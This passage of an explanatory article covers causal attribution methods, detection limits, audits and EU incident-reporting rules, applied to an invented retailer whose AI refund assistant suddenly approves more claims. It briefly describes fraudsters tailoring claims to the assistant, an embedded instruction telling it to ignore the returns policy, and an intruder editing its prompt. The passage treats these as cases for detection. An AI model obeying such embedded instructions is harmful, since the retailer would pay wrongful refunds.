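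channel → request → decision,

where the request includes everything the assistant sees. The variables with arrows pointing at a variable are its parents. A variable's mechanism is the process that produces it from its parents, so this graph has three:

- the traffic mix, P(channel)
- what customers in each channel ask for, P(request | channel)
- the system, P(decision | request).

If the graph is right, multiplying the three mechanisms' probabilities gives the frequency of every combination of channel, request and decision. An analyst can then replace one old mechanism with its new version, keep the others, and calculate the resulting approval rate. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) builds an attribution method on this idea. The method assumes that each mechanism can change without affecting the others and that the graph's arrows stay the same.

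### The Shapley value

The effect of replacing a mechanism depends on which others the analyst has already replaced. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. If *v*(T) is the approval rate after replacing the set of mechanisms T, the share of mechanism *j* is

φⱼ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(those before *j*, plus *j*) − *v*(those before *j*)],

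where the sum covers all *n*! orders of the *n* mechanisms.

The two causes, the traffic mix and the approval rates within channels, can be changed in two orders. Averaging each cause's contribution over both orders gives the same split as the earlier decomposition, 6.5 points for the mix and 1.0 for the approval rates.

The replays let us split the 1.0 further. In them, the new requests raised the partner shops' approval rate by 4 points and the changed system raised it by 1. If neither change affected the app or the website, where approval rates stayed the same, the three causes give these results.

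| Order of replacement (invented case) | Mix | Requests | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, requests, system | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mix, system, requests | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Requests, mix, system | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Requests, system, mix | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| System, mix, requests | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| System, requests, mix | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the top row, for example, the new mix alone raises the overall rate from 16% to 22%. The new requests then raise the partner rate to 44% and the overall rate to 23.2%, and the new system raises the overall rate to 23.5%.

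The shares always add up to the whole change. A mechanism that makes no difference in any order gets zero, and mechanisms that make the same difference get equal shares. Budhathoki and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only division that has these properties and also satisfies a rule about adding games together.

A fair division is not always the most useful one. The system's Shapley value is 0.2 points, or 200 approvals, but restoring the old system during the promotion would have prevented 300. The Shapley value is lower because in half of the orders the system is replaced before the partner shops' traffic grows, and the new system then adds only 100 approvals.

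In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to the averaging. They argue that when the arrows imply a single order, the Shapley value averages over orders that are causally impossible. Their method follows the arrows and gives the top row of the table in the refund case. In their simulations, it came closest to the true shares when two causes changed together, but they had defined the true shares using the same order as the method.

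"Impossible" seems too strong. The arrow from channel to request means that a customer chooses a shop before making a claim there, not that the traffic mix must change before an engineer edits the prompt. Still, if the retailer is deciding whether to reverse the system change, it should use the top row, because reversing the change would recover the 0.3 points.

### Attributing a fall in accuracy

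A change in approvals may be harmless, so an operator may prefer to explain a rise in errors. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the same graph and the same averaging, but *v*(T) becomes the model's average error when only the mechanisms in T have changed. Nobody has data from such a half-changed world, so they estimate it by reweighting old cases. For each replaced mechanism, a case gets the weight

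*w* = [P(new | variable, parents) / P(old | variable, parents)] × [P(old | parents) / P(new | parents)].

A classifier trained on both periods estimates P(new | …), the probability that a case with these values comes from the new period. The first bracket measures how typical the case is of the new period, and the second removes the part that the parent variables explain. If several mechanisms change, the analyst multiplies their weights.

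Suppose breakages rose from a third of partner claims to half. The pooled data would have about 3,333 old breakage claims and 15,000 new ones, so the first bracket is 4.5. New partner claims overall outnumber old ones three to one, so the second bracket is one third. Each old breakage claim from a partner shop therefore gets a weight of 1.5, which is the ratio of a half to a third.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to four in the South. To create a difference with a known cause, they removed many older patients from the training data. They also used only 250 patients from the South, to simulate an operator with few new labels.

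The model's Brier score, an error measure for predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added more older patients to the training data, the score in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This supports the finding about age, but the researchers had no known cause against which to check the other 70% of the rise.

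In another case study, for each of five hospitals, they trained a model to find tumours in that hospital's tissue images and tested it on images from the other four. The method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images, and little to differences in how an image relates to its diagnosis.

A test on artificial photographs of faces provides better evidence of the method's accuracy, because the researchers knew what they had changed. They altered one to six mechanisms in the program that generated the pictures, and compared these with the mechanisms that received the largest scores. The average match ranged from 72% to 100%, depending on the number of changes. Some mismatches were not really errors, since a change that doesn't affect the model's accuracy should score zero.

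Applying the method to errors requires correct answers from both periods, so the retailer can't do that until enough parcels have come back. It can apply the method to approvals immediately because the logs contain every decision.

### Causal system maps

Three variables are too few to find a fault in a large system, but a single graph of every table, setting and program would be hard to use. In October 2025, Leest and colleagues proposed dividing the graph into smaller ones that together form a causal system map. An investigator uses the map to ask which subsystem caused the change, which of its components was responsible, and whether something outside the system could explain it.

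The paper's example is a company that tries to keep customers from leaving. A model estimates each customer's risk of leaving, the company decides whom to contact, and another model ranks promotional offers for them. When the rankings shift, the team responsible for them wants to know why.

The investigator starts with a graph that shows only each subsystem's final output. If the attribution score is concentrated on the decision about whom to contact, the team responsible for that decision may have changed its policy. If it is concentrated on the records of customer activity, which have no parents in this graph, the investigator opens a second graph that shows how the software produces those records.

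The second graph includes intermediate tables and what Leest and colleagues call modulators, such as the rate of parsing errors or the age of the data. A high score for parsing errors identifies the fault. If an intermediate table has a high score and no modulator does, the result shows which component to inspect, but someone still has to read its code and check its jobs. If the high score is for the raw activity counts, where data enters the system, the cause could be a fault at that point or a change in the customers.

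The investigator then checks a third graph, which shows the outside world and might include customers' ages, their real activity and the quality of the service. If poor service explains the fall in activity, the company can decide whether the problem is temporary or the model needs retraining. If none of the known outside causes explains the fall, the result is "Cannot Determine", because the cause may be a hidden fault inside the system or an outside event missing from the graph, such as the release of a new feature.

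Having this outcome is an advantage because Shapley values always add up to the whole change. If the true cause is missing from the graph, its share goes to something else in the graph. The refund graph would divide all 7.5 points among the mix, the requests and the system even if nobody understood why the requests had changed.

The paper proposes and illustrates the maps but does not test them. Its research agenda calls for experiments on simulated systems, case studies at companies and a comparison of attribution methods. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, which reviews 44 studies, similarly found many proposed architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings. The approach also requires software that can trace each decision to the individual records behind it. Existing tools usually trace whole tables or columns, and Leest and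 colleagues describe tracing individual records as an open problem.

### Separating data faults from changes in the population

In October 2026, the same group published a method for a narrower problem, in which the population and the software that records it may both have changed. In the music-service example, assuming that only one had changed gave poor estimates when the other was responsible. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old labelled cases, which they call counterfactual model testing.

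Suppose the refund assistant's lookup of purchase dates now fails for 20% of claims, and the software fills in a default date. The retailer would:

1. Take old claims whose right answers it knows.
2. Replace the purchase date with the default in a random 20% of them.
3. Reweight the claims to match today's customers, using only fields that the fault can't have affected, such as the channel.
4. Run the assistant on the altered claims and compare its decisions with the right answers.

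This estimates the assistant's current accuracy. To find out how much a repair would help, the retailer repeats the test without step 2 but keeps the weights for today's customers.

The researchers tested six faults in three groups. Data could be missing because one field was empty or a whole join had failed. It could be out of date because a daily snapshot hadn't refreshed or a stream of events had fallen behind. The software could also convert the same source data differently because one mapping had changed or a group of calculations had been updated. The researchers added these faults to twelve benchmark datasets and to records of music subscriptions, trip times and loans, all of which already contained differences between populations or periods.

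The table shows the average error in estimating a model's accuracy when data was missing, in percentage points.

| Method | Benchmark datasets | Music subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Ordinary reweighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Matching | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproduce only the population change | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
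| Reproduce both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes usually worked best, but for the loans' F1 score, assuming no change gave an error of 2.90 points, compared with 3.39 for the full method. Accounting for today's population also improved the average estimate of what a repair would gain, on every dataset and for every type of fault tested.

The researchers gave the method information about which faults were present, so these experiments don't show that it can find faults. When they introduced four faults at once and revealed only some of them, the average error fell with each additional fault they revealed.

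A simulation of twelve weeks at the music service shows how the results could guide repairs. An engineer who repaired the largest fault first would have made poor choices. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but fixing it would have gained little, while correcting a table of payment types would have gained the most. In week 12, refreshing an outdated snapshot would have lowered the F1 score.

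In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method didn't detect it. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The reweighting assumes that customers who look alike in the unaffected fields still behave as they did before. Fraud could also break this assumption. If fraudsters had begun to send false claims through the partner shops, and the retailer reweighted old claims by channel, the old claims would include too few false ones of this kind.

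### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

Attribution on a causal graph depends on the arrows. Zhang and colleagues simulated a change in the link between an input and its right answer while the inputs stayed the same. With the correct graph, the input's own mechanism got a score of zero. When they reversed the arrow, the method attributed part of the change to each mechanism.

The retailer would need to analyse late returns and breakages separately, because the arrow points in opposite directions for the two. A single graph for all claims would be wrong for one of them.

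Data alone often can't determine which way the arrows point. Zhou and colleagues count up to 2^(*m*(*m* − 1)) possible arrangements of arrows for *m* variables, which is more than a billion for six. They recommend combining business knowledge with the order of events and statistical tests that can rule out some arrows.

The researchers also compared a full causal graph with an ordinary breakdown of sales figures, using two years of daily data from an online marketplace. For one seller, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and of the rate at which visitors bought something. For another, only the breakdown ranked the purchase rate as the second most important cause. The true contributions were unknown, so the researchers could not tell which method to trust until they ran simulations.

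A hidden common cause can mislead even when all the arrows in the graph are right. Suppose a bargain website tells its readers to buy from partner shops and to describe any fault as a breakage. The website affects both the channel and the request, but the retailer's graph doesn't include it. If the website's readership grows, the graph will show one change in the mix of channels and another in what partner customers ask for, although both have the same cause.

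The retailer could add the referral code to its graph to capture such a cause, but reweighting requires overlap between the two periods. If nobody used the code in the reference week, there are no old claims with it to reweight. The replay test can still measure the system's share of the change, because it runs the new claims directly on the saved system. But it can't show what the same customers would have claimed without the code.

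### Several changes and noisy scores

Changes that happen together can cancel each other out. Suppose an engineer made the assistant stricter in the same week that fraudsters found a story that worked. The approval rate might stay flat, so no alarm would go off and nobody would calculate an attribution. If somebody did, the graph would show a negative share for the system and a positive one for the requests. The retailer could run the calculation every week to catch such cases, but it would then get more false alarms.

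Two changes to the same mechanism are harder to separate, because the mechanism gets a single score. Zhou and colleagues note that a full causal graph may show only that the purchase rate changed, while a breakdown can show which group of customers was responsible. Similarly, a rise in genuine breakages and a rise in false claims would both count towards the requests' 0.8 points. Retraining the model while the data shifts raises a related problem. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the new model and the shifted data, but it gives an upper limit on the change in error rather than each cause's actual share.

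Random error can also give an unchanged mechanism a nonzero score. Budhathoki and colleagues explain that two samples from the same population will give slightly different estimates of every mechanism. They suggest first testing each mechanism for a change and, if the test finds none, estimating it from both periods' data together.

Estimates based on reweighting can need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues simulated a problem with only two mechanisms, one of which had a correct score of 0.169. The table shows the typical error in estimates of that score, calculated from their published averages for the type of classifier they used in the main experiments.

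| Records | Typical error in a score of 0.169 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 records, the error was as large as the score. Businesses that work with daily totals have far fewer observations. Zhou and colleagues report that a full causal graph often gave unstable results when they compared one month with the next, with about 30 daily figures in each, so they compared whole years on the real data. A retailer losing money to fraud this week can't wait a year, but its individual requests give it far more than 30 observations.

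The retailer can measure the noise in its scores by randomly splitting one quiet week's requests into two halves and attributing the difference between them. Nothing changed between the halves, so any scores are due to chance. A score from the promotion week deserves attention only if it is clearly larger than those chance scores, after allowing for the number of requests in each comparison.

### Where attackers appear in the graph

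Suppose the retailer has solved all these problems and knows that changed requests account for 0.8 points. Like the alarms, this figure doesn't show whether the cause is a bad batch of kettles or a group of fraudsters, because both change P(request | channel).

A better graph can separate some of these cases. If the retailer adds the condition of the goods as a cause of the request, it splits one mechanism into two: how often goods are broken, and what customers claim about goods in a given condition.

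| Event (invented case) | Mechanism that changes in the simple graph | Mechanism that changes in the better graph |
|---|---|---|
| A factory ships a bad batch | Requests | Condition of the goods |
| Fraudsters say that working goods are broken | Requests | Claims about goods in a given condition |
| A shop wrongly tells customers to report any return as a breakage | Requests | Claims about goods in a given condition |
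| An engineer makes an approved change to the prompt | System | System |
| An intruder edits the prompt | System | System |

The better graph distinguishes the bad batch from the fraud, but the retailer can use it only after inspecting returned goods from both periods. It still traces the fraudsters and the honest customers who followed bad advice to the same component, and does the same with the intruder and the engineer. More data would make the scores more precise but would not distinguish the cases within each pair, because the graph has no variable for the customers' beliefs or the engineer's authority.

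In a case study unrelated to attacks, the attribution by Budhathoki and colleagues also showed where a difference arose but not why. Using 30,718 records from a US census dataset, they divided the difference in income between men and women among education, occupation and income itself. Nearly all of it came from differences in occupation between men and women with the same level of education. To explain why their occupations differed, the researchers turned to other studies of factors such as choice of degree and caring for relatives, which were not in their graph.

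Attackers also violate the method's assumptions. Budhathoki and colleagues consider only changes in which independent mechanisms are replaced, and explicitly exclude adversarial manipulation. A fraudster watches what the assistant approves and changes the next claim accordingly, so the requests depend on the system. Suppose an outdated returns policy made the assistant slightly too lenient, and fraudsters noticed and sent hundreds of false claims. The calculation might attribute most of the extra approvals to the change in requests and few to the change in the system, even though the fraudsters would not have sent those claims without the outdated policy.

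The causal system maps carry a similar risk. Investigators using them check last whether a natural change outside the system explains the shift, but fraudsters are also outside the system. If the retailer's map listed "more customers report breakages" as a known outside cause, an investigator could mark a fraud as explained and close the case.

Knowing where the change occurred still helps investigators decide which records to examine next. They can check orders, payments and returned goods if the requests changed, or access records if the system did.

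## Deciding when the logs fit more than one cause

The invented retailer has traced most of the partner shops' extra approvals to claims that came through one referral code. Its logs fit three possible causes of those claims: a genuine recall, a shop's mistaken advice and organised fraud.

### A limit on every test

Suppose a test reads the logs and answers either "attack" or "promotion". It can raise a false alarm during an ordinary promotion or miss a real attack. Let A be the set of all possible logs that the test would call an attack. If P(A) is the chance of such logs in an ordinary promotion and Q(A) is the chance in an attack, then

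false alarm + miss = P(A) + [1 − Q(A)] = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)].

The last bracket can't be larger than the biggest gap between P and Q for any set of logs. Statisticians call that biggest gap the total variation distance, or TV. Therefore

false alarm + miss ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The proof doesn't depend on how the test works, so the limit applies to a simple threshold, a neural network and an experienced investigator who sees only the logs. A test that decides partly at random can't beat the limit either, because it is an average of non-random tests.

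If the logs fall into a few categories, the total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns of probabilities.

| When the claim arrives (invented case) | Ordinary promotion | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 20% | 10% |
| Afternoon | 50% | 40% |
| Night | 30% | 50% |

The differences are 10, 10 and 20 points, so the total variation distance is 0.2 (half their sum), and the two error rates must add up to at least 1 − 0.2, or 80%. Calling every night claim an attack gives a false alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 50%. These add up to 80%, so no rule can have a lower total.

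More claims help here because the two causes produce different shares of night claims. With 100 independent claims, the retailer could raise an alarm when more than 40 arrived at night, and the two error rates would add up to about 4%. But the retailer would have to know that the true shares were 30% and 50%. If the share of night claims in honest promotions ranged from 25% to 55%, a week with 50% would be ambiguous however many claims it contained.

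Fraudsters can also send their claims in the afternoon. If they match honest customers in everything the logs record, TV is zero and the error rates add up to at least 100%. A test with 5% false alarms then misses at least 95% of attacks, which is no better than ignoring the logs and accusing one week in 20 at random. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help, because the two causes still produce the same data. This holds only if the match covers the whole record. Fraudsters whose claims look honest one by one might still send them in bursts, which a longer record could show.

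When the logs fit more than one cause, engineers need to record additional information to tell the causes apart. Leest and colleagues make this point about data faults. In the music-service example, engineers can tell a failed join from a real loss of interest if software records whether each join succeeded. This works only in the parts of the system where they have installed that software.

For attacks, the new record has to be one the attacker can't control. Kulinski and colleagues assume the attacker controls only some of the sensors in a network, because otherwise there would be "no hope of detecting anything from sensor data alone". A customer controls the wording of a refund claim, but not the courier's delivery record or the notes of the warehouse worker who opens the parcel.

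### Weighing the signs as odds

When the logs are more likely under one cause than another, the retailer can calculate how far they should change its mind. It starts with a prior, the probability of an attack before considering the signs. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × P(sign | attack) / P(sign | no attack).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a sign in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless surge. With a prior of 5%, the odds of an attack are 1 to 19. A sign with a ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 19, or about 34%. This is far from proof, because harmless surges are so much more common that many of them also show the sign. A second, independent sign with a ratio of 8 raises the odds to 80 to 19, or 81%.

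Two signs are independent if the presence of one doesn't make the other more likely, both among attacks and among harmless surges. Signs from a single referral code are often not independent, because one event can produce several of them.

Suppose a fraud-prevention company has classified 25 attacks and 50 harmless surges at many different shops.

| Sign (invented case) | Attacks with the sign, out of 25 | Harmless surges with the sign, out of 50 | Likelihood ratio |
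|---|---|---|---|
| Most accounts are new | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| Claims repeat the same wording | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 12 | 2 | 12 |

Together, the two signs multiply the odds by 12, not by 80 (10 × 8). Once the retailer knows that most of the accounts are new, the repeated wording multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The odds are then 12 to 19, a probability of 39%. Multiplying by 80 would have given 81%.

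The joint ratio is uncertain because it depends on just two harmless surges. If the company had found four, the ratio would be 6 and the probability 24%. If it had found one, the ratio would be 24 and the probability 56%.

### Where the prior comes from

The retailer can't take its prior from the company's records, because a third of those cases are attacks only as a result of the company choosing to collect 25 attacks and 50 other cases. The retailer needs to use its own history of similar alarms. If it investigated 40 and found that two were attacks, its prior would be 5%.

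Because the prior rests on only two cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. With a joint ratio of 12, the final probability could be anywhere from 7% to 71%. The history may also be biased, because an attack that investigators mistook for a busy week counts as harmless. If the prior describes weeks that had an alarm, it already includes the alarm, so the retailer shouldn't count the jump in approvals again as a sign.

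To fill some of the gaps with judgement, the retailer could ask several investigators for a prior before they see the signs, and keep their answers separate until everyone has replied. If the answers range from 2% to 20%, it should do the calculation with both ends of that range, because a single figure would suggest more agreement than there is.

### When attackers learn the signs

Likelihood ratios are based on past attacks, and new attackers can learn which signs investigators look for and avoid them. Suppose fraudsters learn that the retailer is suspicious of new accounts, so they buy old ones. In the company's records, most accounts were not new in 40% of attacks and 94% of harmless surges. An investigator who still relied on these figures would treat the old accounts as evidence against an attack and lower its probability from 5% to about 2%.

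A sign that is hard to fake should stay useful for longer. Anyone can reword a story, but a customer needs a broken kettle to return one. The retailer should record when it collected the cases behind each ratio, and give less weight to a ratio once the sign is widely known.

Someone could also fake the signs of an attack. A partner shop that wanted a rival's customers blocked could send crude, repetitive claims through the rival's referral code. The calculation would correctly indicate manipulation, but an investigator might blame the rival.

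### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to get new evidence is to find out whether the decisions were right. The retailer randomly picks 200 of the code's 1,900 approved claims, and staff check each one against the returned goods, the courier's records or photographs. They find that 120 of the 200, or 60%, were unjustified.

The margin of error is about 6 points, so between 54% and 66% of the 1,900 approvals were probably unjustified. The best estimate is 1,140 wrongful refunds, which total £45,600 at an average of £40 each. If the retailer had audited only the claims that looked most suspicious, it could not have estimated the total this way.

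The audit needs a firm definition of "unjustified", because some customers won't answer a request for a photograph, and a missing reply doesn't prove that a claim is false. If 30 of the 120 had not replied, the audit would have shown only that between 45% and 60% of the sample was unjustified. Checkers also shouldn't know which claims came through the code, and their sample should include partner claims without it. If 60% of those were unjustified as well, the problem wouldn't be specific to the code.

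A result of 60% almost rules out a genuine recall, because nearly all the claims would be valid in that case. But no set of labels can distinguish fraud from bad advice.

Once the audit rules out genuine claims, the chance of an attack depends largely on how likely bad advice seemed beforehand, a guess that nobody paid much attention to at the time. The two signs left the odds of an attack at 12 to 19. If 18 of the 19 parts on the harmless side stood for genuine claims and 1 for bad advice, the audit removes the 18 and leaves odds of 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of an attack. If bad advice had been 6 of the 19 parts, the odds would be 12 to 6, or 67%. More audits would not help to settle that split, but a telephone call to the partner shop might.

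### Holding out some of the traffic

Besides auditing after an alarm, the retailer could have staff decide a random 1% of all claims every week without the assistant. This would give it a regular supply of right answers, including for claims that the assistant would have refused. With 100,000 claims a week, staff would decide 1,000 of them, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each.

In the promotion week, about 20 of the code's 2,000 claims would have gone to staff, and 11 or 12 of those would probably have been unjustified. That is enough to reveal a problem this large, but not a rise from 5% to 8%. The retailer can send staff a larger share of the claims from cohorts where it expects trouble.

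If the assistant learns from its past decisions, the retailer can also test possible causes by letting a frozen copy handle a random share of live claims. If the learning version approves a larger share of claims than the frozen one in the same week, the season and the promotion can't explain the difference, because both versions received the same mix of customers. The retailer should assign whole accounts or orders to a version, not single requests, or a fraudster could keep trying until a claim reached the more lenient one. Even then, fraudsters with many accounts can take a story that worked on one version and use it on the other.

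### Checking who and where it came from

Provenance checks trace an input to its source. For the referral code, the retailer can find out which account or shop created it and ask what message went out with it. If the shop still has an email telling buyers to "choose broken as the reason", that is much stronger evidence for bad advice than any pattern in the claims. For a document the assistant looks up, the retailer can check the record of who last edited it.

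Identity checks can show that many accounts belong to one person, for example because they share a bank card, although families and offices share cards too. The checks show less about why that person opened the accounts. Asking every customer for identity documents would be excessive for investigating 2,000 claims made through one code.

### Removing one element

The earlier replays compared old and new versions of the system and the requests. A replay can also run the same claims through the same system with one part of each claim removed. When the retailer removes the free text, in which customers describe what happened, approvals of the code's 2,000 claims fall from 95% (1,900) to 42% (840), which is close to the normal rate for partner shops.

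The assistant would therefore not have given most of the extra approvals without the text. This doesn't show that the text was false. A person with a broken kettle also has to describe the damage, and the assistant would be right to refuse a claim without a description.

Three more replays would make the result easier to interpret. The retailer could remove the text from ordinary partner claims to see how much approvals normally fall. It could also keep the text and remove the code. If approvals stayed at 95%, the code would only indicate where the story had spread. Finally, it could paste the text into old claims it knows were invalid. If the assistant approved those too, the wording would be overriding the other facts in the claim.

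The unjustified approvals found in the audit may not be the same ones that depended on the text in the replay. About 1,140 of the 1,900 approvals were unjustified, and 1,060 depended on the text if no refused claim became an approval in the replay. The two groups could share anywhere from 300 claims to all 1,060. The retailer can settle this by checking the replay result for each of the 200 audited claims.

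| Result (invented case) | Harm | Cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit finds 120 of 200 approvals unjustified | About 1,140 wrongful refunds | Not a genuine recall, but otherwise open | Not shown, because customers may have followed bad advice |
| Removing the free text cuts approvals from 95% to 42% | Not shown, because valid claims need a description too | The text produced most of the extra approvals | Not shown, because a shop's template could have the same effect |

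The wording of a text can be better evidence of intent. A text that contains an instruction to the assistant, such as an order to ignore the returns policy, has no obvious honest purpose. But people who copied the text may not share the writer's intent.

### Acting before the cause is known

The retailer can't keep paying £45,600 a week while it investigates. It can compare what each option would cost in another week like this one. Suppose staff reviews cost £3 per claim, reviewers miss one false claim in ten, and each wrongly refused customer costs £30 in complaints and lost business.

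| Action on the code's claims (invented case) | Cost if 60% of approvals are unjustified | Cost if all are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant to decide | £45,600 | £0 |
| Have staff review every claim | £10,560 | £6,000 |
| Refuse every claim | £22,800 | £57,000 |

Human review is better than refusing everything in both columns. It also costs less on average than leaving the assistant alone if the chance that the claims are bad is above about 15%. The retailer could therefore have started a review before the audit, whether it believed the correct figure of 39% or the inflated 81%.

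If the retailer had considered only refusing every claim or doing nothing, the inflated figure would have changed the decision. Refusing every claim becomes cheaper than doing nothing once the figure reaches about 71%, so an investigator who counted the overlapping signs twice would have turned away every customer with the code.

These decisions depend on harm more than intent. A review stops most of the wrongful refunds whether the customers are fraudsters or have followed bad advice, so the retailer can start one before knowing which. Intent matters later, when the retailer decides whether to close accounts, call the police or apologise to customers.

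A reversible action is best when the cause is uncertain, because the retailer will probably learn more within days. It can release a delayed refund later, but may never recover money it has already paid. The delay can still harm the customer, since someone who needs the money for rent can't reverse a missed payment. The retailer should therefore set a date to end or renew the review, and should check small refunds quickly.

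The retailer gives up even less by pausing learning. If it leaves the code's claims out of its training data for two weeks and they prove genuine, it can add them later and has missed only a small update. If the assistant learns from the claims and they prove false, engineers will have to restore an earlier version and retrain it.

Rolling back to an earlier version is most useful when replay points to the system as the cause. It would help less here, because the saved version approved 44% of the promotion week's partner requests and the current version approved 45%. A rollback might also remove a correction that other customers need. If an unauthorised person had edited the prompt, though, restoring the approved text would be the obvious first step, even if the editor's motive were unknown.

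Any of these actions can destroy evidence. Engineers should copy the running version, its documents and its logs before they roll anything back. The retailer should draw its audit sample before it visibly tightens its checks, because fraudsters who notice the change may stop using the code and leave only honest customers in the sample.

### A legal duty to report suspicion

Some organisations have to report on intent before they can establish it. Under Article 23 of NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, an organisation that becomes aware of a significant incident has to report it in stages to a national response team or another competent authority.

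| Report | Deadline | What it must include about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Where applicable, whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Any update to that suspicion, and technical signs of an intrusion where available |
| Final report | One month after the notification | The type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident |

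If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The directive requires only a suspicion at the start and a likely cause at the end, so the organisation doesn't need proof at either stage. Under Article 23, notifying does not by itself increase an organisation's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

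The duty covers medium-sized and larger organisations of the types listed in the directive's two annexes, such as energy companies, hospitals and cloud computing providers. It also covers some organisations of any size, including telecoms companies and domain name registries. The second annex includes online marketplaces but not general retail, so the invented retailer, which sells only its own goods, is probably outside the directive unless it also belongs to another listed category. It could count as a marketplace if it let other traders sell to consumers through its app.

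Even a marketplace would have to decide whether it had suffered an "incident", which the directive defines as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An intruder who edits the assistant's prompt seems to meet this definition. A customer who lies on an ordinary refund form may not, since the form and the software worked as intended. The directive doesn't mention AI models or false claims, so a company in this position would need legal advice.

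The incident must also be significant. A separate Commission regulation for marketplaces and other digital companies, also on EUR-Lex, sets one threshold at a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Companies that can't determine the loss must estimate it. The £45,600 from the audit is about a tenth of the fixed sum, but smaller incidents can count together if they happen at least twice in six months and share an apparent root cause. So whether a company has to report a series of small incidents can depend on whether it thinks they have the same cause.

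Suspicion can also determine by itself whether an incident counts as significant. Under the regulation's article on marketplaces, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 11*, an incident is significant if a "suspectedly malicious action" compromised the integrity of data related to the marketplace. Without that suspicion, the same damage has to affect more than 5% of the marketplace's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. Suppose someone changes the returns policy that a marketplace's assistant looks up, and 2% of its EU users, fewer than 1 million people, get wrong decisions. The change meets this test if the company suspects an intruder, but not if it thinks an employee made a mistake.

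The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, rather than at the first alarm. According to the regulation's introduction, that happens once an initial assessment gives the company "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. It must make that assessment promptly, so it can't postpone the deadlines by declining to look. The company needs this certainty only about whether the incident occurred, and suspicion is enough on the question of malice.

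National law applies these duties to companies, and some countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for adopting the directive. France's National Assembly passed its bill only on 17 November 2026, with the same steps of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). Members of both chambers still had to agree on a text before the final votes, according to Alliancy's *NIS 2*.

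The reporting system may also change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying these rules. They want each country to have a single national entry point for reports instead of the proposed EU-wide one, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The law firm Kennedys, which analysed the original proposal in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, expects Article 23's thresholds, deadlines and stages to stay the same.

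Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a proposal in the same package to allow 96 hours for reporting breaches of personal data. This longer deadline is easy to confuse with the deadlines above, but it applies to a separate duty under data protection law. An incident can trigger both duties.

Article 23 of NIS2 doesn't say how strong a suspicion must be before an organisation has to report it. A company covered by NIS2 should therefore agree on a standard in advance, such as reporting a suspicion whenever its investigators are actively pursuing an attack as a possible explanation. It can then state the evidence and the main innocent explanation in the early warning, and correct both in later reports.
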